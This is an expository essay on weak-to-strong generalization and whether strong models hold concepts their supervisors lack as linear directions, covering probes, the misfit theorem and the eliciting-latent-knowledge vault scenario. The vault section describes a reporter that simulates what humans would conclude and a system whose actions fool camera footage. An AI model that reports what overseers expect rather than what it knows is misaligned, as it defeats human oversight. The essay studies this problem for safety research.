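# Whether concepts beyond a supervisor's understanding are linearly available in strong models

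## What it means for a concept to be beyond a supervisor and available in a model

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model (the strong model), trained on labels from a less capable supervisor, ends up more accurate than that supervisor. AI safety researchers study it because people increasingly have to train models whose work they cannot check. Most mathematical accounts of the effect assume that the strong model already represents the concept it is meant to report, in a form that a very simple readout can extract. There is good evidence for this assumption for familiar concepts, such as whether a film review is positive, but it remains an open question for concepts that the supervisor cannot judge or does not have.

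Suppose a strong model reviews a program, judges it unsafe to run, and gives a reason, but the reviewers cannot tell whether the reason is right. They want to train the model to report such judgments truthfully, but they do not know which reports to reward. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a similar case, in which a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of complicated code and nobody can reliably say whether the code is safe to run.

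Part of the imagined case has already happened. By late May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 1,726 were real. The reviewers were short of time, but a security engineer who looked at a flaw could usually tell whether it was real, whereas the reviewers in the imagined case have looked and still cannot tell.

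Burns and colleagues were hopeful about such cases. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user wanted, so the supervisor only has to elicit what the model already knows. But they cautioned that today's models learn from text full of human judgments, which may make human-level knowledge unusually easy to elicit, while superhuman knowledge "might be more latent". A more precise answer requires an account of what it means for a model to hold knowledge in an easily extracted form.

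### Activations, directions and linear probes

A neural network processes an input x in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The activations at a given layer form a vector h(x) with d entries, where d is in the thousands for a large language model. A direction is a fixed vector w of the same length. Researchers read it by taking the dot product w·h(x), which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A linear probe is a direction together with a threshold t, and it outputs "yes" when w·h(x) is greater than t. Researchers fit w and t on the activations of labelled examples without changing the network.

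Take d = 2. Suppose that at some layer a model adds (2, 1) to its activations when a program is unsafe, and (2, 3) when the program handles network traffic. Four programs then look like this:

| Program | Unsafe? | Network traffic? | Activations (h₁, h₂) | 3h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | no | yes | (2, 3) | 0 |
| C | yes | no | (2, 1) | 4 |
| D | yes | yes | (4, 4) | 4 |

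Neither number is enough by itself, because B and C share the same first entry, and B, which is safe, has a larger second entry than C, which is not. But the direction (3, −2) with a threshold of 2 classifies all four correctly, because network traffic contributes 3·2 − 2·3 = 0 to the score. The construction follows a similar one, with features for cats and happiness, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), which stresses that the vector along which a model writes a feature, here (2, 1), can differ from the vector that reads it, here (3, −2).

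A concept is linearly available when some linear probe can read its value from the activations on the inputs that matter. This requires more than the model writing each concept along its own direction. If we add a third property to the example, such as the program being old, and the model writes it along (1, −1), the safe programs are at (0, 0), (2, 3), (1, −1) and (3, 2). These four points surround program C at (2, 1), so no straight line can separate the safe programs from the unsafe ones. Yet all eight combinations of the three properties have different activations, so a lookup table would recover each property perfectly.

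Garg and colleagues bounded the number of neurons a layer needs to encode m features when at most k are present in any one input. If the decoder may be non-linear, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough. If it must be linear, the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) neurons, and on the order of k² log m are enough. A layer can therefore hold far more linearly readable features than it has neurons, but the number of neurons it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of features present at once.

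A linear probe is a better test than a more powerful one because a powerful probe can learn the concept from the labels by itself, in which case its success would show little about the model. However, a linear probe can fail even when the model contains the information.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that the name covers several claims. One is about constant offsets between word vectors ("king" to "queen", "man" to "woman"), and another is about what a linear probe can decode. Only the decoding claim bears directly on linear availability.

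Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong claim, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak claim that some are. The strong claim has known counterexamples (several language models place the days of the week around a circle), and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of it "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture of current language models. The weak claim has a great deal of support, but it is of little use to the code reviewers because it doesn't establish whether the judgment they care about is a direction.

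Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that no counterexample can refute the weak form, since its defender can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". They propose that every claim specify the model, the location in the model, the feature and the set of inputs. A feature then counts as linearly represented if some linear map, plus an offset, predicts it on those inputs with an average error below a stated tolerance.

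Whether a probe finds a concept in a model depends partly on how the concept is defined and which inputs are tested. The definition matters most here. Researchers trained probes on a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, but when the researchers changed the concept to "mine or yours", accuracy rose to 99%. They could make that change because they already understood both concepts. Nobody can try a better phrasing of a concept that nobody has. Results can also change with the inputs. Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The new inputs that matter to a supervisor are the ones the supervisor cannot label, so a probe's score on labelled data is at best indirect evidence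 of how it performs on them.

Whether a concept is linearly available can depend on the layer. Suppose a hypothetical layer represents a program with two entries: h₁ is 1 if the program takes a lock on some memory, h₂ is 1 if it releases one, and each is 0 otherwise. Call the program faulty if it does exactly one of the two. The faulty programs sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the sound ones at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no line separates them. If a later layer adds a third entry, h₃ = h₁h₂, the score h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is 1 for every faulty program and 0 for every sound one, so the fault first becomes linearly available at that layer. Availability can also differ between models, so a result for one may not hold for its successor.

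Lee and colleagues caution that a successful probe shows only that a concept is readable from the activations. Testing whether the model uses the concept when producing its answer requires an intervention, in which the activations are changed along the probe's direction to see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Three ways a concept can lie beyond a supervisor

The reviewers' trouble with the unsafe program could have quite different sources, and the prospects for training differ with them.

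The mildest case is a hidden fact, where the supervisor has the concept but cannot tell whether it applies to the case at hand. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a sixteen-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. The maintainers fixed the flaw once they heard of it, so they plainly had the concepts they needed. Similarly, a biologist who knows what contamination is may read a careful paper about a line of breast-cancer cells and have no way to tell from it that cells of another type overgrew the line years earlier.

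A test is impractical when the supervisor can say what would settle a question but cannot do it at the time. For example, it is impractical to test the claim that no input will ever make a program leak a secret. Herley (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, notes that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. A mathematical proof can show that a stated model of the system has a stated security property, but it can take a lot of work. According to Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, verifying the 8,700 lines of code in the operating-system kernel seL4 took 200,000 lines of proof. At that ratio, the million-line program would need about 23 million lines of proof. Similarly, a trial of whether a drug taken from the age of forty halves the risk of dementia at eighty would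 be simple to design but would take forty years. Tools and time can make an impractical test practical, and its result then serves as an outcome label, meaning a label that comes from a later event or a mechanical check rather than from anyone's judgment.

seL4 also supplies the example of a missing concept, where the supervisor has no such concept and could not state a test for it. The proof covered confidentiality. Four years later came Spectre, an attack on the processor's habit of running instructions ahead of time and discarding the ones it turns out not to need. The discarded work leaves small differences in timing, and from these an attacker can infer secrets. Nobody before 2017 had anticipated the harm, as Böhme wrote in *SoK* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper. The boundary is a little blurred here, since engineers had long known that timing can leak secrets in other ways.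 Böhme also files under "unknown unknowns" an Android tool that kept the cropped-off parts of images in the file, which looks more like a hidden fact: any user, if asked, would have said that cropping should delete them. A cleaner case comes from chemistry. Lead from uranium ores has a different atomic weight from ordinary lead, and a chemist in 1890 who met the discrepancy would have looked for an impurity. The idea of isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses, arrived only in 1913.

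Most experimental evidence comes from near the mild end. Burns and colleagues made their weak supervisors by training small models on correct labels, so each supervisor had a rough version of the concept but applied it badly.

### Computation, direction, labels

Whether the reviewers can train the model to report what it has found depends on three questions. The first is whether the strong model computes the concept at all, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on the concept. The second is whether the concept is a direction at some layer, on the inputs that matter. The third is whether the labels this supervisor can produce are enough to find that direction among all the others. The weak-to-strong theorems mostly assume that the answer to the first two is yes. The worry that a model may divide up the world differently from people, known as ontology identification, already arises with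 the first question.

A model can act on a judgment without representing it as a direction. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which picks its moves partly by searching through possible continuations. When it prefers one move to another because of a long search, the preference results from the whole procedure, and the reasons may not be readable anywhere inside the network.

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) examined eight code models on pairs of C programs, each pair consisting of a vulnerable program and its repaired version. They took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and in 87–88% of pairs the vulnerable version lay further along it. But the best probe for labeling single programs as vulnerable or secure had an AUROC of only about 0.65. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable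 program outscores a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is guessing.) So these models had a direction for "riskier than this other version" but not for "unsafe". The two results can both hold because programs differ from each other far more than a program differs from its own repair. If one pair scores 5.2 and 5.0 and another scores 2.2 and 2.0, each pair is in the right order, but no single threshold separates the vulnerable programs from the repaired ones.

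The models were small, at 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, which limits what this result shows. A simple non-linear probe did no better than the linear one, so these models may barely compute "unsafe" at all, in which case the failure falls under the first question. The direction may also partly track how code differs before and after any edit, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

Asking the model would avoid the need for labels, but its answers can miss information that a probe detects. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, compared the two methods in five open models on real vulnerabilities in Python code. On types of flaw absent from its training data, a probe ranked the vulnerable function above its repair in 61–67% of cases, a modest signal. When asked for a written verdict, the same models gave the same answer for both functions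 in 72–97% of cases. The probe's lead shrank but did not vanish when the models reasoned step by step and Wiryadi used the probability of a "yes" instead of the written answer. However, fitting the probe required pairs of flawed and repaired functions, which exist because somebody had already understood those flaws. No such pairs exist for a concept the reviewers lack.

In the earlier example, a supervisor's labels can fail to identify the direction for unsafe programs even though the model contains it. Suppose the supervisor does not understand what makes programs unsafe and marks every program that handles network traffic. The direction (−1, 2) gives A and C a score of 0 and B and D a score of 4, so it fits these labels perfectly, and training will find it. Correct labels can also be too few to identify the direction. If the supervisor labels only the two programs that are easy to judge,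 A as safe and D as unsafe, then (3, −2) and (−1, 2) both fit with a threshold of 2, but they classify B and C differently.

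## The case that strong models already hold the target as a direction

Labels that fit two directions equally well are less of a problem if one direction is already much more prominent in the model's activations. This is roughly the optimistic view of weak-to-strong generalization, which builds on Burns and colleagues' hope that the supervisor only has to elicit what the model knows. On this view, the model learned the concept in pretraining, and labels with many mistakes may be good enough to point to it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) compares the strong model to a person who speaks several languages and is learning Italian, and who can draw on their Spanish and French in a way that someone who speaks only English cannot.

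### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues gave the view its first large test. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each task, they trained a small model (the supervisor) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model (the student) on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate the ceiling on its performance. Their main statistic, the performance gap recovered, is the fraction of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

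Students outperformed their supervisors on almost every task, but by very different margins. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when the two models were close in size. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10%. Burns and colleagues did not settle why students did so poorly on this last task. The result is awkward for the optimistic view, because judging an assistant's answers is much closer to the code reviewers' job than judging the tone of a film review.

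On the language tasks, training that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Both results make sense if a large model already has a well-formed version of the concept, which agrees with most of the labels and contradicts the mistaken ones.

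Burns and colleagues called such a concept "salient" to the model. They did not define salience exactly, but suggested that how well a linear probe reads the concept could be one measure. On a subset of the language tasks, probes fitted to the final layer with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network on correct labels reached 82%, so the final activations did not hold the best available answer entirely as a direction. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on the weak supervisor's labels before fitting a probe with correct labels, the probe reached 78%.

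Training on flawed labels had therefore made the true concept easier to read than before. The labels did more than point to the concept, because they also rearranged the activations. However, the last step, fitting the probe, required correct labels. If the reviewers fine-tuned their model in the same way, a good direction for "unsafe" might well appear, but they would still have no way to fit the probe that reads it.

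Salience can also increase without any labels. Before the weak-to-strong training on the preference task, the researchers trained the models to predict the text of the conversations and answers, ignoring which answers people had preferred. Recovery rose by roughly 10–20%.

A smaller experiment used images, partly to avoid the human judgments in the language models' training text. The strong models came from DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was 56.6% accurate. Linear probes on the larger DINO model reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. So categories can be linearly readable in a model that learned without category labels, although these were still categories that people had defined.

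Recovery also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. In one test on science questions, the supervisor was a linear probe that used only some of the entries in a model's activations, and the student was a probe that used all of them. The student could reproduce all of the supervisor's mistakes, and it improved very little on the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than its labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, and average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

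### The misfit theorem

Charikar and colleagues proved that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, provided the student can express the target. This explains much of the pattern.

Let g be the target, y the supervisor's labels and s the trained student, each a function that assigns a number to every input. Write ⟨f, k⟩ for the average of f(x)k(x) over inputs, and ‖f‖² for the average of f(x)². The supervisor's error is ‖y − g‖², the student's error is ‖s − g‖², and the misfit is ‖y − s‖². Let S be the set of functions the student can learn. If training adjusts only a linear readout, S contains every function of the form v·h(x), where h(x) is the vector of activations. The proof needs S to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in S is also in S. Linear readouts meet this condition because a weighted average of two of them is another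 linear readout. Training picks the function in S closest to the labels, so s is the projection of y onto S.

The proof has four steps.

1. Write y − g as (y − s) + (s − g) and expand the square: ‖y − g‖² = ‖y − s‖² + ‖s − g‖² + 2⟨y − s, s − g⟩. The theorem follows if the last term is not negative.
2. Take a small step from the student towards the target, to the function s + a(g − s) with a between 0 and 1. This function is a weighted average of s and g, so it lies in S if g does. Realizability enters here, and nowhere else.
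3. Since s is the closest function in S to y, the new function cannot be closer: ‖s + a(g − s) − y‖² ≥ ‖s − y‖². Expanding the left side and cancelling gives 2a⟨s − y, g − s⟩ + a²‖g − s‖² ≥ 0.
4. Divide by a and let a shrink to zero, which leaves ⟨s − y, g − s⟩ ≥ 0. Reversing the sign of both factors gives ⟨y − s, s − g⟩ ≥ 0, the term from step 1.

Hence ‖s − g‖² ≤ ‖y − g‖² − ‖y − s‖².

The result is attractive for oversight because anyone can measure the misfit without correct labels, by comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's. It also accounts for the experiments on mistakes. A student that can reproduce all of its supervisor's errors has a misfit near zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. A linear readout cannot reproduce most random errors, so both the misfit and the gain are large.

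For a linear readout, realizability is the same as linear availability, with a numerical score in place of a yes-or-no verdict. The theorem therefore assumes the property that is in doubt for unfamiliar concepts. It assumes nothing about the labels, but it bounds only how much the student improves on them, and a student trained on labels unrelated to the target can improve on them and still be badly wrong.

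Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on artificial data and on chemistry problems, such as predicting how readily a molecule dissolves. A 12-layer model pretrained on molecules served as the strong model, and much smaller two-layer models acted as supervisors. The gain tracked the misfit closely. For one property, a molecule's affinity for fats, the student's error exceeded the supervisor's error minus the misfit for all eight supervisors, by 0.04 to 0.17 on errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. This cannot happen if the assumptions hold exactly. The limited amount of data may account for part of the excess, and imperfect realizability for the rest.

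The proof covers only squared error on numerical outputs, whereas "safe or unsafe" is a classification. Other researchers have since extended it to more measures of error.

### When the student cannot express the target

A small example shows how much depends on step 2. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be three functions of the input that are orthonormal, meaning that each has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two is 0. They could stand for three unrelated properties of a program. Errors are then sums of squared differences between coefficients. Suppose the student can learn any combination of e₁ and e₂ but not e₃. Projecting the labels onto what it can learn then deletes their e₃ part.

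Let the target be e₁ and the supervisor's labels be 0.8e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.5e₃. The supervisor's error is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.30. The student learns 0.8e₁ + 0.1e₂, with an error of 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The misfit between the student and the supervisor's labels is 0.5² = 0.25, which equals the difference between their errors.

Now let the target be 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₃, most of which the student cannot express, and let the labels be 0.6e₁ + 0.2e₂ + 0.5e₃. The supervisor's error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. The student learns 0.6e₁ + 0.2e₂, so its error is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, about five times the supervisor's. The misfit is again 0.25, so anyone relying on it would wrongly expect the student to improve on the supervisor.

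There is an exact formula for the gain whenever S is a linear space, as it is for linear readouts. Split the labels into a part the student can express and a part it cannot, y = y_in + y_out, and split the target in the same way, g = g_in + g_out. The student learns y_in. The two errors are

supervisor: ‖y_in − g_in‖² + ‖y_out − g_out‖²

student: ‖y_in − g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖²

Subtracting the student's error from the supervisor's gives ‖y_out − g_out‖² − ‖g_out‖², which simplifies to ‖y_out‖² − 2⟨y_out, g_out⟩. Since ‖y_out‖² is the misfit,

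gain = misfit − 2⟨y_out, g_out⟩.

In the second example this is 0.25 − 2(0.5 × 0.8) = −0.55, which matches 0.13 − 0.68. The student loses when the supervisor is partly right about something that the student's readout cannot express.

The magnitude of the correction term is at most 2√(misfit × ε), where ε = ‖g_out‖² is the error of the best readout the student could have learned from correct labels. So the student is certain to beat its supervisor if the misfit is more than 4ε. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues has a similar correction of order √ε, plus terms that shrink as the number of labelled examples grows. But estimating ε requires correct labels, and ε is unlikely to be zero even for familiar concepts, judging by the ten-point gap between probing and full fine-tuning in Burns and colleagues' experiment.

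A different case may be more typical of concepts beyond the supervisor. Suppose the labels are the same as before, but the target is 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₄, where e₄ is a fourth property that neither the student's readout nor the supervisor's labels contain. The supervisor's error is now 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.93 and the student's is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The gain equals the misfit, 0.25, as it would if the target were realizable, but the student has missed most of the concept. A student outperforming its supervisor is therefore poor evidence that the strong model holds the target as a direction.

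### What other proofs assume

The misfit theorem holds for any labels, with the strong model's features fixed. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2024) assumed more about the labels and showed that a student can learn from very poor ones. Their supervisor learns from a few correct labels and barely beats chance. If it then labels enough new examples, a student trained on them still approaches perfect accuracy, in some regimes even where the same student would fail if trained on the few correct labels. This works because the true label depends on one direction along which the strong model's features vary a lot. The supervisor's own direction has a small component along the true one, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. Training on many labels strengthens the true component and leaves the others too weak to matter.

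Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tied how well the student generalizes to each model's principal representations, roughly the directions that dominate its activations. They measure how much of the correct labels the supervisor's principal representations miss but the student's capture. If this amount is small, the student generalizes well, however closely it has fitted the supervisor's labels. The amount is as large as possible for a concept that is prominent in the student and absent from the supervisor, so the condition for good generalization fails there.

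Weak-to-strong generalization does not require pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, count four theoretical papers that show it without pretraining. In one, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave both models fixed random features and made the student's network wider than the supervisor's. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, let the student learn its own features. Their data imitate pictures in which an easy clue (a dog's face), a hard clue (its tail) or both reveal the label. The supervisor, a linear model, is right exactly half the time on pictures that contain only the hard clue. The student, a two-layer network that could in principle get every picture right, can learn the hard clue from the supervisor's labels if enough pictures contain both clues. This is presumably because the supervisor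 labels those pictures correctly from the face, and the student sees the tail alongside it. With plentiful data, the student reaches almost zero error early on, but in their experiments further training eliminated its advantage.

Most recently, Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to relax the assumption that the strong model already has the exact direction. The table compares their assumptions with the others.

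| Proof | What it assumes about the target | What it assumes about the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | A readout of the strong model's activations computes it, exactly or with a small error | Nothing |
| Wu and Sahai | It is the sign of one direction, among those along which the strong model's features vary most | Its features contain the same direction, less prominently |
| Xue and colleagues | The strong model would learn it perfectly from correct labels (a simplification they say they can drop) | The student's principal representations pick up little of what the supervisor's miss |
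| Medvedev and colleagues | No pretraining; a wide network with random features can capture parts of it that a narrow one cannot | It is a narrower network of the same kind |
| Oh and colleagues | No pretraining; the student's architecture can express it without error | It can use the easy clue, which often appears together with the hard one |
| Awano and Suzuki | It depends on one unknown direction inside a known subspace | Its neurons already point almost exactly along that direction |

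A subspace is a flat slice of activation space, like a plane within a room. Awano and Suzuki suppose that for each task, pretraining has narrowed the search for the target direction to a subspace but has not identified the direction itself. In their simulation the inputs have 1,024 dimensions and the subspace has 128. A random direction in the full space typically has a dot product of about 0.03 with the target direction, where 1 means the two coincide. For a random direction in the subspace, the dot product is about 0.09. Starting in the subspace matters a lot because the number of training steps in their theorem depends on the subspace's dimension, not the full space's. In the simulation, the student's neurons that started close enough to the target reached a dot product of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Ordinary training on correct labels had not converged after 20 million steps, although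 that comparison also changed the inputs and how the algorithm used the labels.

This is weaker than linear availability, since the strong model no longer has to hold the finished concept. But the proof requires a very capable supervisor. Every neuron in it must already point nearly along the target direction, and its output must be close to the correct answer. Awano and Suzuki show that training a small model on the target task, with plenty of correct labels, can produce such a supervisor. The student then recovers the direction from the supervisor, though the supervisor's error limits how close an alignment the proof can guarantee. The student's advantage is that it learns this task while keeping features for other tasks that the supervisor never had.

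The theorem therefore does not cover a concept that nobody has, because nobody could supply the correct labels needed to produce a supervisor aligned with it. The proof also assumes that nearly all the student's training inputs fall within the right subspace, so the student must already be able to produce examples that bear on the concept. In the code review case, the theorem would require a model that can generate programs illustrating the danger the reviewers do not understand, and a small, reliable judge of that danger.

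### Probes across pretraining

If pretraining supplies the direction, weak-to-strong generalization should improve as the direction forms. Yao and colleagues tested this by repeating the weak-to-strong experiment on checkpoints saved during pretraining, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, with models of about a billion parameters as supervisors. Each student trained on 4,000 examples to pick either the more helpful or the more harmless of two answers. They also fitted linear probes with correct labels at every checkpoint.

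For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student failed to beat its supervisor. It then improved quickly and levelled off, and probe accuracy followed a similar curve. The next table shows how much of the variation in the student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints (R²) probe accuracy and evaluation loss each account for. Evaluation loss measures how badly the model predicts text and involves no particular concept.

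| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases and tied in the fourth. Yao and colleagues suggest that probes might one day predict whether weak supervision will work before anyone runs the training.

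The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers describe the student as a linear readout attached to a frozen network. If so, both accuracies come from linear readouts of the same model and differ mainly in the labels, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. Both accuracies also rise steeply over the first 50 checkpoints, as would nearly anything else a model learns early. The proposed forecast needs probes fitted with correct labels, which the reviewers do not have.

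The study also includes a theorem where the target again depends on one direction. The theorem models pretraining as finding the dominant direction in the data, and the student starts from there. If that direction is close enough to the target, training on weak labels moves the student closer until the supervisor's bias prevents further improvement. The proof guarantees this only for a starting angle of about 0.6 to 6 degrees, depending on the functions involved, but in simulations starting points up to about 50 degrees away seemed to work. From a random start, the student fails to learn the hard concepts that the theorem covers even with correct labels, at least when the number of examples is proportional to the dimension.

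The theorem makes explicit the optimistic view's central assumption, that what varies most in the pretraining data must lie near the concept the supervisor cares about. This is easy to believe for helpfulness and harmlessness, because people have written so much about both. Yao and colleagues leave code generation and complex mathematical reasoning to future work.

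## The case that a model's concepts may not match ours

The optimistic view assumes that the strong model represents the world in roughly the supervisor's terms, and so has the target concept. Researchers doubted this well before anyone ran a weak-to-strong experiment. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has goals defined in terms of one model of the world and then adopts a better model that lacks those terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this worry into a problem about training neural networks.

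### The vault and the diamond

The scenario involves a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would like best.

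The footage can look normal even when the diamond is gone. Some sequences might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing an untouched room in front of the camera. If the predictor forecasts the footage correctly in such a case, it presumably represents the tampering internally, since the tampering explains why the footage looks normal. The owners want to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that internal representation. The answer is hidden from them, but it involves no unfamiliar concept, because everybody understands what it means for a diamond to be gone.

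The obvious method is to train a second network, the reporter, on the predictor's activations, using cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The human simulator infers what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and the actions. The two disagree only where a person would be fooled, and the training data contain no such cases because nobody could label them. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes. In weak-to-strong terms, it is a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, so the misfit theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

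To make the argument concrete, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which. They did not expect real networks to have such a neat structure. They tested ideas through a game in which one player proposed a way to train the reporter and the other described a possible world where it would fail. The world only had to be possible because they wanted a training method that works however the predictor reasons.

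### Where better labels run out

The first improvement is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. The operator labels the outcome correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer. However, a reporter that simulates an ideally careful person, who checks all hundred flaws, still gets every label right.

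That reporter fails when the AI uses something that no person would think to check. Christiano and colleagues imagined an attack that corrupts the computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors. It happens under conditions that look harmless and relies on physics that humans don't know. The diamond disappears, the footage shows it in place, and the careful simulated person finds nothing wrong. People lack the concept needed to understand the cause, but they would understand that the diamond is gone if they were told.

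The next proposal is to have AI assistants speed up science until people understand what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues granted that the assistants might be honest and capable, but objected that this could take too much computation. The predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, and people may not be able to acquire the same knowledge with a similar amount of computation. They compared a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does, and thought the second could easily take much more computation to train. They wanted a method that needs little more computation than the unsafe system, because developers may otherwise skip it. With so little extra computation, the assistants might teach people only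 part of what the predictor knows, and the reporter would then simulate well-informed people who still don't know about the transistors.

The comparison with AlphaFold relies on an intuition about efficiency that nobody had measured. If the intuition is right, people could skip science and use gradient descent to search directly for the change to their own Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. Christiano and colleagues replied that the best Bayes net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". Anyone who adopted it would predict the footage very well but be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. They call this an ontology mismatch. Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of such a model correspond to the things people care about.

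A simple example of a mismatch is a model that thinks in terms of atoms or fields where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues found this example useful but thought such a case unlikely. They worried more about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's variables are not recognizable as abstractions at all. They also saw some grounds for hope in a thought experiment. If aliens gave us the code of the simulation we live in, we might need only a few years to locate ourselves in the code, even if discovering the simulation's rules unaided would have taken tens of thousands.

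### How complicated a translation can be

If a concept is linearly available, its direct translator is just a linear probe, which takes only a few thousand numbers to write down. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar but more general idea, penalizing complicated reporters in the hope that direct translation is the simplest way to answer. A human simulator has to model how people reason, but the size of that model does not depend on the predictor. The direct translator may have to grow with the predictor, and they saw "no obvious upper bound" on its complexity. If it kept growing, the human simulator would eventually be simpler.

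Restricting a reporter to one direction is about the strictest complexity penalty available, and it rules out a reporter that simulates a person from scratch. But if the predictor has already computed whether a person would think the diamond is there, the reporter could still read that from a single direction. Christiano and colleagues raised the same concern about single neurons. If the true answer isn't a direction, the reporter cannot express it, and training will find some other direction that fits the easy cases.

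Whether the answer is a direction depends on how the model stores the relevant information. Suppose the diamond is somewhere on a corridor that runs from −2 to 3, and the vault occupies 0 to 1. One predictor stores the diamond's position as a single number x. Any linear score on x only rises or only falls along the corridor, so if a position inside the vault scores above a threshold, so do positions beyond one of its walls. No threshold separates inside from outside, even though x determines whether the diamond is in the vault.

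A second predictor divides the corridor into ten half-metre cells and stores one feature for each, equal to 1 if the diamond is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The vault is two of these cells, so the sum of their features is 1 when the diamond is inside and 0 otherwise. A third predictor stores x and x². The direction (1, −1) gives the score x − x² = x(1 − x), which is positive only between 0 and 1.

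| Position x | In the vault? | Sum of the two vault cells | x − x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | no | 0 | −2.64 |
| 0.7 | yes | 1 | 0.21 |
| 2.3 | no | 0 | −2.99 |

All three predictors encode the diamond's location, but only the second and third represent "inside the vault" as a direction. The first might compute x² at a later layer, but training would encourage this only if it improved predictions, as it would for a predictor that has to forecast alarms at the vault's walls.

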